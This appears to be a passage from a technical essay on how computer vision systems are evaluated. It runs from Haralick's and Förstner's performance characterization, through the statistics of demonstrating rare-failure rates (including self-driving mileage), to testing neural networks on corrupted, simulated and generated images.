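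The predicted pan variance exceeded the observed variance at every position, by at most about 19%. One likely reason is that the designers used an upper limit for the error in the person's direction. Overpredicting is safe because it widens the view. If the errors are normally distributed, a margin designed for 99% probability would give 99.5% at position 4. The predicted tilt variance was slightly too low at four positions. At position 7, the worst of these, the same margin would give about 98.7%. A variance measured in 100 trials is uncertain by about 14%, so differences this small may be chance.

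The table is good evidence for the predicted variances but weaker evidence for the promised 99% success rate. A variance mainly reflects typical errors, while the failures come from the largest errors, such as when the program mistakes something else for the person's feet. At the promised rate, 100 trials would contain about one failure. Greiffenhagen and colleagues found the system reliable in long experiments, but they don't report how often the face was in the picture, or the misdetection and false alarm rates they measured.

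Their analysis identified operating limits in the room, beyond which the zoom became too imprecise to meet the user's tolerance. They had expected this because the assumptions behind the formulas fail there. An operator can respect such a limit because it can be marked on the floor. A condition that excluded people whose clothes match the carpet would be much harder to enforce.

The method also worked outdoors. In *On the Performance Characterisation of Image Segmentation Algorithms*, Southall and colleagues analyzed a two-stage vision program for a farm vehicle that treats crops and weeds differently. They measured error rates for each stage and for the two combined, using labeled images of the vehicle's typical working conditions, whereas the Siemens team derived error rates from a noise model.

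### Four objections

In the mid-1990s Förstner, a University of Bonn specialist in measuring from photographs, collected ten common objections to the method in *Pros and Cons Against Performance Characterization of Vision Algorithms*. He considered each one partly true and replied to it.

Many researchers objected that the models are wrong. Image noise isn't exactly normal, cameras are badly calibrated, and no model captures the clutter behind an object. Förstner agreed that all models are strictly wrong, but replied that engineers need models that are useful for a task. Engineers can often show that a neglected effect is small compared with the noise, and they can check predicted errors against the data. If five measurements of the same edge are predicted to have a standard deviation of 0.1 millimeters but have one of 0.2, the program can multiply its variances by four before passing them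 on, whatever caused the discrepancy.

But this correction can't detect an error that all the measurements share. If a badly calibrated camera shifts all five edges by a millimeter, the edges still agree with each other as well as before. Förstner himself warned that shared errors mislead in both directions. They make averages look more accurate than they are, as with the Kinect scans, and make differences look less accurate than they are. Suppose a range sensor has a calibration error of 2 millimeters and independent noise of 1 millimeter. The difference between two distances has an error of only 1.4 millimeters, because the calibration error cancels, but a user who ignored the correlation would calculate 3.2.

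It is fair to judge models by their usefulness, but some aren't useful. In medical imaging, a model can be wrong because patients vary and some have diseases the model doesn't include. *Theoretical Foundations of Computer Vision* (1998), the report of a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, includes a working group's conclusion that the error from a wrong model could be orders of magnitude larger than the algorithm's inaccuracy. Covariance propagation would then describe the algorithm's inaccuracy precisely but leave out the larger error from the model.

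Another objection was that vision systems are too complex, since many small programs interact in ways that depend on the image. Förstner proposed dividing the system into modules and combining their quality measures level by level. He reported that this had worked for longer chains of his own, even with strongly nonlinear steps. A second working group at Dagstuhl wanted to evaluate each module once and reuse the result in any larger system, but doubted that this was possible. A module in a new system receives errors from the modules before it, and its original test may not have included errors of that kind.

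Critics also pointed out that ground truth, the correct answers for test images, is expensive to obtain. Förstner proposed that institutions share the cost. Survey agencies had already supported a university's tests of programs that compute positions from aerial photographs, in which people checked large numbers of points in the field, because the agencies wanted the results. Sharing the cost doesn't address the second part of the objection, that however many examples a tester collects, nothing guarantees that the next one will be of the same nature. Förstner replied that only a mixture of theory and testing makes performance predictable. Theory can extend a result to untested conditions, but only if the theory is right about those conditions.

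The last of the four objections was that simulations are not reality. If the same model generates the images and predicts the errors, a match between the predicted and simulated errors is not evidence about real scenes. Förstner conceded this completely. He defended simulations for finding coding mistakes, studying how an algorithm behaves as conditions vary, and replacing mathematics that is too hard to do by hand, but he wanted real experiments to adjust the models to reality. The Siemens team did both, using simulation to check their algebra and the eight positions to check their models. Ramesh and Haralick's earlier test of the boundary formulas had used only simulation.

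Förstner's reply to a further objection, that evaluation depends on the task, comes close to a modern statistical guarantee. The user specifies a required quality q₀ and a minimum probability P₀, and may use any algorithm a with settings t for which

P(quality of the result > q₀) > P₀.

The probability is over the images that the task will supply, so someone has to find out what those images are like. Förstner thought this required learning from examples. At Dagstuhl, Ramesh described doing this for a program that interprets tennis broadcasts. People annotated recorded video, and he estimated the distributions of the relevant quantities from their annotations and used those distributions to design the program's decision rules. With such distributions, an engineer can average an algorithm's error over the inputs of a particular application. Haralick's protocol had not provided such an average,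 because it weighted all conditions equally.

### Traffic light programs

Vision is usually one part of a larger system, and the rest of that system has to know when to trust it. Förstner therefore wanted vision modules to be *traffic light programs*, which attach one of three signals to every result:

- Green: the result is correct, and the program states its quality.
- Yellow: the result may be correct but needs checking, and the program lists the possible errors.
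- Red: there is no result, or it is certainly wrong, and the program gives possible causes.

In Haralick's scheme, an algorithm reports its result as reliable or unreliable. The main addition to this scheme is a yellow signal. When the calling program receives one, it could take a second picture or ask a person, and it could use the list of possible errors to decide what to check.

Förstner worked out the quality measures for a program that locates an edge. The noise in the image determines the standard deviation of the edge's position. If the program fits a straight segment to a slightly curved edge, there is also a constant error of l²/(24r), where l is the length of the segment and r is the radius of the curve. For example, if a 20-pixel segment has a standard deviation of 0.05 pixels and the tolerance is 0.1 pixels, a program that checked only noise would report the result as acceptable.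 But if the edge belongs to a circle with a radius of 100 pixels, the constant error is 0.17 pixels, which exceeds the tolerance. Lengthening the segment to 40 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.035 pixels but raises the constant error to 0.67 pixels.

A traffic light can be wrong when the program doesn't check for the relevant problem, in this case curvature. Förstner defined a green light to mean the result is correct, but a program can't guarantee that from noisy data. Traffic lights therefore have error rates, as do Haralick's reliability check and modern methods that let a neural network abstain from answering.

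### What the field adopted

In September 1994 the journal *CVGIP* printed Haralick's paper on performance characterization with five short replies from other researchers and his response. But in 1998 the organizers of the Dagstuhl workshop, who included Haralick, wrote that the field still lacked a well-founded and generally accepted methodology. Courtney, from the company Visual Automation, told the workshop that vision engineers had little of the knowledge about failures that aeronautical and civil engineers rely on, and that customers often rejected vision products as a result.

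Some researchers looked for ways to avoid the mathematics of error propagation. At Dagstuhl, Meer, who had written one of the 1994 replies, and his colleagues proposed using the *bootstrap*, a statistical method based on resampling. The tester estimates the noise from the image itself, adds new noise of the same kind many times, and observes how much the output varies. This works for programs too complicated for error propagation. It also comes much closer to treating the program as a black box, since the tester doesn't have to derive how each step turns input errors into output errors.

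By 2008, researchers had adopted the testing part of Haralick's program much more widely than the prediction part. Thacker, Clark and colleagues (2008), including Ramesh, Courtney and Beveridge (another of the 1994 respondents), reviewed the field in *Performance characterization in computer vision: A guide to best practices*. They wrote that the field had historically emphasized new algorithms, but that validation on particular data sets and problems was becoming more important. They still began with the familiar complaint that designers cannot reliably predict how an algorithm will respond to a new problem.

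They were also slow to adopt Haralick's statistics. In *Experimental Protocol For Document Image Algorithm Evaluation*, he observed that a point estimate is not enough when a system has to meet a performance requirement, yet papers on evaluation seemed to use mostly point estimates.

### Why benchmarks took over

Component models gave way to benchmarks, which in vision are shared sets of test images with correct answers, partly because of cost. The University of Washington issued three databases of scanned documents with carefully checked answers, which any developer of text-recognition software could use. At Dagstuhl, Phillips described three methods of adding distortions, coffee stains and water marks to these pages. Developers could then create new test images for a fraction of the original cost, because they already had the correct answers. Perturbation models therefore remained in use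 for making test data.

A benchmark is also much easier to apply to someone else's program. Ramesh and Haralick's boundary formulas require a separate derivation for each kind of edge finder, while a benchmark needs only the program's output. Phillips and Chhabra used one to compare three complete systems that turn scanned drawings into lines and arcs, without modeling how any of them worked.

Academic rewards pushed in the same direction. Förstner reported that conferences seemed to value new ideas more than tested old ones. Doctoral students did much of the research, and they understandably wanted to finish their theses rather than document the weaknesses of other people's algorithms. Benchmarks fit these incentives better, since researchers can run a new algorithm on existing images and publish the score. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on observations by people in the field,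 not on a study of what researchers did and why.

The conference tutorial *Evaluating Segmentation* (Martin, 2004) considered three ways to know whether a program that divides images into regions is good. It labeled the first, results that look good on two images, "not acceptable". Haralick (1989), in *Methodology for Experimental Computer Vision*, had criticized experiments on only a few images, so by 2004 this part of Haralick's message had been accepted. The second way was to show that the program improves a complete vision system, but the only system Martin cited was fictional, a joke about a "complete implementation of the human visual cortex" from a conference in 2020. The third, which Martin wanted to discuss, was a good score on a standard benchmark.

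Learned features are the other common explanation. A *feature* is a quantity that a program computes from an image for use in later steps, such as the brightness gradient in an edge finder. Designers used to choose features by hand, so they could calculate how noise affected them and say what their correct values were. In a deep neural network, training adjusts all the steps together to improve the final answer. The thousands of intermediate numbers often have no meaning a person could label, so a tester lacks the correct values that the step-by-step method starts from.

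There is little direct evidence that learned features displaced component models, and the timing suggests that they were not the original cause. Greiffenhagen and colleagues noted in 2000 that the field was moving toward statistical learning, and they objected that someone still had to choose a probability model suited to the application. But deep networks came to dominate vision only in the 2010s, when benchmarks were already standard. Deep networks more likely removed the main alternative to benchmarks than created the demand for them.

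Benchmark scores also have weaknesses. Many object detection benchmarks count an object as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than a threshold. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose one detector finds 95% of pedestrians with an overlap of 0.6, and another finds 85% with an overlap of 0.8. The first wins at a threshold of 0.5 and the second at 0.75. *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (2020) shows that such choices do change how algorithms rank. A performance characterization would report both detectors' results at every threshold so that the user could choose.

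A benchmark score is also weak evidence of how a system will perform in real use unless the test images represent that use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue from statistical theory and experiments that choosing a representative set of test images is probably not feasible in many domains. If they are right, collecting more images won't be enough to answer the old objection that the next image may be of a different kind from those tested.

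## How much testing does a bound on rare failures need?

A test set can represent real use perfectly and still be too small to support a bound on a rare failure. In *Performance Assessment of Near-Perfect Machines*, Haralick (1989) calculated how large a test a buyer of inspection machines needs when the false alarm rate must be below 1 in 10,000. If the buyer accepts any machine whose measured rate is no higher than the required one, a test on 10,000 parts allows at most one false alarm, and an accepted machine has only a 0.45 probability of meeting the requirement. With 100,000 parts and at most 10 false alarms, the probability is 0.83.

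These are probabilities about the machine, so they depend on a *prior*, which describes what the buyer believes about the error rate before the test. Haralick used a uniform prior, which treats every rate from zero up to a maximum as equally likely. The maximum has little effect on the result. His assumption that errors on different parts are independent affects it much more.

The 0.83 is an average over all the machines that pass, including those with no false alarms. A machine with exactly 10 false alarms has only a 0.42 probability of meeting the requirement, by Haralick's formula. A buyer who wanted a probability of at least 0.95 for every accepted machine could allow no more than four false alarms.

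But a stricter test also rejects more good machines. If the buyer allowed no false alarms in 100,000 parts, 90% of the machines that meet the requirement would fail the test. Haralick's compromise is to allow nine, which makes the share of accepted machines that are bad and the share of good machines rejected both equal to 12.5%. Doubling the test to 200,000 parts only lowers them to 8.9%.

### Tests without a failure

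Safety engineers often ask for a simpler result, a long test with no failures. The bound from such a test needs no prior. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses a small risk δ, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence, and rules out every p for which a clean test would have been less likely than δ. The largest remaining value is the upper bound:

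p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ −ln(δ)/n.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the bound after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A bound of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more trials.

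Each failure during the test increases the amount of testing needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten. A machine with 10 false alarms in 100,000 parts therefore has an upper bound of 1.7 in 10,000, and the buyer would have to reject it.

A system must be much better than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails exactly 1 time in a million has a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. A system twice as good has a 22% chance, and one ten times as good has a 74% chance. A developer whose system doesn't pass may want to try again with new inputs, but a system exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests, so whoever judges the result has to know about the failed attempts.

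### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is reasonable. A system that just meets the limit still has a probability of about 0.1 of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they conclude that nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate for complex software before it enters service.

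Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. Their example is a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

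Testers could try to save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement, but the later bugs can be too rare to find in practice. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after programmers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

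Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the rare ones remain. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because retraining one to correct a mistake can change its output on many other inputs.

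Redundancy is another possible shortcut. If separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote, the system fails only when at least two of them are wrong at the same time. The system would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently, but testers can't establish independence at such low failure rates. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would estimate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

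Littlewood and Strigini made their main argument in Bayesian terms, by asking what an observer should believe after a test. Someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. The chance of a further failure-free period as long as the test is therefore only 50:50. To expect a billion hours with even that modest probability, the observer needs a billion hours of testing or strong evidence from elsewhere.

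Evidence from other products has limits too. If a company has used the same development method for ten products and all ten proved reliable enough, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough. That is encouraging but well short of near-certainty, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

Very reliable systems do exist, but the argument is about what engineers can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from operating many copies. The argument also allows that some systems are easy to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing are enough to reach their one-in-a-billion target for a system that receives only one input a month, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

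In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. With longer tests, other doubts become more important, such as whether the program that judges the results is correct. The same doubt applies to the labels used to test a pedestrian detector. If 1 label in 10,000 is wrong, a perfect detector would appear to fail about 300 times in a test on 3 million images.

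### How far must a self-driving car drive?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car needs 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. The other calculations allow for failures during the test and need far more miles:

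| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the car is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row gives a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing.)

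Testing for crashes takes about 170 times fewer miles than testing for deaths because crashes are that much more common. Developers can therefore measure crashes and estimate deaths from them, but only if they know what share of a self-driving car's crashes will be fatal. The share for human drivers may not apply, since a car that eliminates drunk driving but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian will have different kinds of crashes.

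On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the fleet of 100 cars silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins. Jones's fleet would already be mass operation. Both points are correct. A large robotaxi fleet in service accumulates miles quickly, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk that the test was meant to measure.

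Strigini also accepted that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes during the test, which is normally false. Developers update their software far more often than once in 12.5 years. The calculation is still useful as a best case, because a developer with too few miles under ideal conditions also has too few under real ones.

### What a million frames are worth

These figures assume independent trials, but tests of vision systems often use consecutive video frames, where misses tend to cluster. The within-clip correlation ρ measures this dependence. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the probability that a second frame chosen at random from the same clip fails, given that the first failed.

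Micheals and Boult (2004), in *Is the Urn Well-Mixed?*, derived the variance of an error rate measured on grouped data. Comparing it with the variance for independent data gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would measure the rate equally well. For n frames in clips of m frames each, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a within-clip correlation of ρ = 0.1, a million frames from 1,000 clips give about as much information as 1,000,000/100.9, or roughly 9,900, independent frames. If the detector makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is then about 3 in 10,000, rather than the 3 in a million that a million independent frames would give. Filming 1,000 more clips like these would double the effective sample, while recording the same clips at twice the frame rate would add almost nothing.

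A test without failures gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to take its value from other data. A more cautious tester can count each clip as one trial. If 1,000 independent clips of equal length contain no failure, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of all such clips contain one. The share of failing frames can't be higher than the share of clips with a failure, so the bound per frame is also 0.3%. This is a thousand times weaker than the bound for a million independent frames, but it holds for any correlation within clips.

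The tester also has to know what the groups are. Micheals and Boult tested a face recognition program with 1,024 photographs of 256 people. They displayed the photographs on a screen and photographed them again from a distance, in all kinds of weather over several months. When they grouped the results for clear days by person, the standard formulas underestimated the variation between repeated experiments by orders of magnitude. The main cause was that pictures of different people were taken at the same times. After they shuffled the times, the large discrepancy disappeared. In a road test, the shared factor might be the day, the city or a dirty camera.

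Dependence also arises when testers reuse the same examples. Five photographs of each of 50 people give 250 photographs but over 30,000 pairs showing different people. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated tests of this size in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* and found that 95% intervals that treated the pairs as independent contained the true false acceptance rate less than 95% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, with its variance adjusted for the dependence. The bootstrap methods they tried were unreliable for very low error rates. For example, if a test contains no failures, every resample of it contains none either, so the bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero.

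Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Successive inputs tend to be similar, so once they reach a region where the program fails, they may stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the program's memory and make the next failure more likely. In some of the scenarios they analyzed, an assessor who suspects such clustering should have less confidence in the software after seeing no failures in a test than after seeing a few. A plausible explanation is that a system with rare but long bursts of failure would also usually produce a long run without failures, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts.

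### Adding evidence from before the test

A company would have some reason to think a car is safe before putting it on the road, and using that evidence can reduce the test mileage needed. But it is hard to express the evidence as a prior without adding unjustified beliefs. Haralick's uniform prior, for example, assigns a probability to every range of error rates, although the buyer may have no evidence about most of them.

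*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for only a few statements, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. It then considers every prior consistent with these statements and uses the one that gives the least favorable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any driving, that the death rate per mile is no higher than the design goal ε. Let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The least favorable prior places the confident share θ exactly at ε, and the remaining doubt just above p, where a road test has the most difficulty exposing it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

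c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Solving for the mileage gives, to a close approximation,

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, to reach 95% confidence. With 10% prior confidence, it must drive 476 million, considerably more than Kalra and Paddock's.

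The saving is real only if the initial 90% confidence is justified, because the driving only raises it to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also suggest considering how often similar systems with similar verification proved safe. This is sensible, but the subsystem has to detect when to stop. If it relies on the same neural network to detect pedestrians, verifying the rest of it does little to show that the car will stop for pedestrians the network misses.

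With this method, no amount of driving can justify a claim better than the design goal, because the assessor has offered no evidence about lower rates. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the calculation without a prior would require about 435 million after one death. The 90% confidence covers every rate down to a minimum that they set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the least favorable prior places the whole 90% at that minimum, where a death is almost impossible, so the death sharply lowers that confidence.

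The same approach can carry evidence over to a new software version. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its design goal but can judge the new one only by comparison with the old.

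### Making failures more common in simulation

In a simulator, the tester can choose which situations the car meets. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) again be 1 for a failure in situation x and 0 otherwise, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of x on the road and in the simulated test. Then

Σ f(x) · P(x) = Σ f(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · Q(x).

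The left side is the failure rate on the road. The right side averages over the simulated test, weighting each failure by P(x)/Q(x). A failure in a situation that the tester made 1,000 times more common therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a cyclist crosses in dense fog on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits the cyclist on 1 in 100 of those trips. The collision rate is 1 in a million, and a tester would need about 100 million ordinary trips to see 100 collisions. If half of the simulated trips include a cyclist in fog, 20,000 trips are enough, which is a five-thousandth as many. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so 100 collisions in 20,000 trips give the correct estimate of 1 in a million.

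However, only 10,000 of the simulated trips cover conditions other than cyclists in fog. If some other hazard caused a collision on 1 in 100,000 of those trips, the true rate would be 11 times the estimate, but the test would have a 90% chance of missing that hazard. The estimate would still look precise because it is based on 100 observed collisions. With no collisions in the 10,000 other trips, the tester can only conclude that their collision rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A tighter bound requires either many more of these trips or a separate argument that all the dangerous situations are known.

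Testers often don't know beforehand which situations to make more common, so they use an *adaptive search*. The program simulates some trips, keeps those in which the car came closest to a collision, changes details such as the cyclist's speed or the density of the fog, and repeats. This is a good way to find faults, but the number of failures it finds isn't a failure rate, because the search is designed to produce unusual situations. To get a rate, the tester has to keep track of how likely those situations are on the road.

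*Multilevel splitting* does this by dividing a rare event into stages. The tester might estimate how often the car comes within 10 meters of a cyclist, then how often a trip that gets that close continues to within 5 meters, and so on down to a collision. If each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of a collision is 1 in a million. With 1,000 simulations per stage, the tester needs about 6,000 in total instead of many millions.

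Estimates from importance sampling and splitting depend on how accurate the simulator is. If cyclists cross in fog three times as often as the tester assumed, collisions with them in fog will happen at three times the estimated rate. Förstner says simulations need checking against real experiments, and that includes how they model fog.

An adaptive search or a splitting calculation also needs warning signs that lead toward the failure. A car that brakes a little too late in many situations will have many near misses before it has a collision, and the search can follow those. But Littlewood and Strigini observed that software often fails on a particular, non-obvious combination of events rather than under gradually increasing stress. A detector might recognize pedestrians reliably in ever thicker fog yet miss a person carrying a large mirror on a clear day, and a search that kept thickening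 the fog would not find that failure.

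## What replaces the noise model when the component is a neural network?

Simulated tests and Ramesh and Haralick's boundary formulas both need a model of the images a system will receive. For an edge finder, an engineer could calculate the output errors from a few quantities, such as contrast and pixel noise. This calculation does not work for neural networks, so researchers now measure errors on altered, simulated and generated images. They also have a proof for one narrow kind of change.

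### Why the calculation breaks down

An engineer could still apply Haralick's covariance formula to a neural network, since software can compute the network's derivatives, but the network is far from linear. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and the input is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The derivative at 0.8 is zero, so first-order propagation gives an output error of zero, even though noise pushes the input over the threshold about 25% of the time. A large network has millions of such units, and a change in the image can switch many of them at once.

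An engineer also doesn't know which properties of the image to put into the calculation. A pedestrian detector's errors may depend on posture, clothing, background or a texture that nobody has a name for. Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019) point out in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* that the specification consists only of training examples, so it can't identify these properties. Testers therefore look for them afterward, often with tools like those surveyed by Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022). People label each test image with properties such as an object's size or how much of it is hidden, and the tool breaks down the errors by property. This can show that a network misses small pedestrians, but not how a property that nobody labeled affects the errors.

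Many of a network's errors also have nothing to do with noise. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On one benchmark, nine models got between 9% and 15% of the questions wrong with unaltered images. Haralick's protocol assumes that a sound algorithm handles ideal images correctly and that perturbations cause the errors. The content of an image alone can cause these models to make errors, so a tester needs to model scenes as well as noise.

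### Corrupting test images

The simplest substitute is to keep the perturbation model and measure its effect on the network. The tester adds blur, fog or noise to labeled photographs at several strengths and records the network's accuracy at each one. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C (2019) applied this method to a large collection of everyday photographs and became the standard test of its kind.

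Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar conditions. Developers now train vision models on huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and compressed photographs. A high score may therefore reflect that training rather than an ability to cope with new conditions. Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models matched or outperformed the best people. This is good evidence that some models can handle distortions that were rare in their training, but it is weak evidence of how a model would perform on any particular road, because cars won't encounter distortions like the mosaic. The more certain a tester can be that a distortion is new to the model, the less it tends to resemble real conditions.

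Saxena and colleagues tested 42 ordinary corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the image upside down. Severe darkening lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, similar to looking through slightly frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Resampling or warping the image did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points. One model answered 88% of the questions correctly with the images and 40% without them, so a loss of 34 points removed about 70% of the benefit it got from seeing the image. With 869 questions, a single model's accuracy is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so the largest drops can't be chance. The models were fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems may have different weaknesses.

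These results show that it is risky to set an operating envelope by how bad an image looks to people. An engineer might exclude dark streets but allow a slightly misted lens, even though the mist is more dangerous.

A corruption benchmark produces much the same kind of table as Haralick's protocol, with an error rate for each strength of each perturbation. Both omit how often each condition occurs. The corruptions also leave the scene unchanged. For example, a photograph of a sunny street with fog added lacks the headlights drivers would turn on in real fog, and still shows cyclists who might have stayed at home.

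### Simulating whole streets

A graphics simulator can change the scene as well as the image. Ramesh, by then at Goethe University Frankfurt, worked on such simulators with several colleagues. In *Model Validation for Vision Systems via Graphics Simulation*, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) treated the simulator as the first stage of a pipeline, as in the 1990s work. Wrong assumptions about the street lead to wrong pixels, which may lead to a wrong conclusion about the vision program. They wrote this chain as a function but considered it too complex to derive, so they measured its effect by running the same tests on simulated and real images.

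The group then applied simulation to deep learning. The simulator of Veeravasarapu, Rothkopf and Ramesh (2016), in *Model-driven Simulations for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, scatters buildings, trees and vehicles at random over the ground and gives each one a shape, size and direction. Ramesh and Haralick had used the same kind of random scatter for false edge pixels. The simulator also supplies the correct label for every pixel, which saves the cost of labeling by hand. The researchers trained a network to mark the buildings, pedestrians and other parts of a street scene, then tested it on photographs of European cities. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true areas:

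| Training images | Overlap on real photographs |
|---|---|
| 5,000 simulated | 42.1% |
| 20,000 simulated | 46.4% |
| 20,000 simulated, then 300 real | 68.1% |
| 3,000 real | 69.5% |

Beyond a modest level of accuracy, rendering the light more accurately hardly helped. Veeravasarapu and colleagues suspected that the objects were the problem, because these came from online collections that didn't match the style of European buildings.

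Part of the gap may have little to do with simulation. In earlier results that Veeravasarapu and colleagues compiled, the best pedestrian detector trained on video game images had an average miss rate of 23.8% on a set of real photographs. A detector of the same type missed 14.4% when trained on photographs from that set, but 32.3% when trained on a different set of real photographs.

Both experiments measure how useful simulated images are for training, not whether a simulated test predicts real performance. The street model's main weakness for testing is that it draws most properties uniformly and independently, so it wouldn't put children near a school, or a pedestrian behind a stopped bus, more often than chance.

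### Generated images that are no longer valid

Generative models learn from photographs how to turn a list of random numbers into a new image. A test generator starts with a list whose image the classifier labels correctly. It makes many slightly different versions of the list, keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and repeats until the classifier assigns a different label.

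The new label isn't necessarily a mistake. The search may have turned a 5 into a 6, or into a smear that nobody could read. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, therefore had 364 people check the images, with two people judging each one. In one test on house numbers, the search produced an apparent failure from all 95 starting images. The assessors agreed that 22 of the results were valid house numbers, and only 4 of those still showed the original digit. In one test on pictures of pizza, they accepted all 73 images, and 63 still showed a pizza. The raw count of failures was thus about 24 times the number of confirmed mistakes in the first case and only 1.2 times in the second. (Some of the unconfirmed house numbers may have been valid, because the count leaves out images on which the two people disagreed.)

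Automatic checks are cheaper than human raters but less reliable. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that two automatic checks agreed with the judgments of 220 people 78% of the time on whether an image was valid. These checks measure how closely an image resembles the training images, so they can't detect that a realistic 5 has become a realistic 6. On house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their original label. *TestifAI* (2026) shows that a common measure of realism can also give the same score to recognizable and unrecognizable images.

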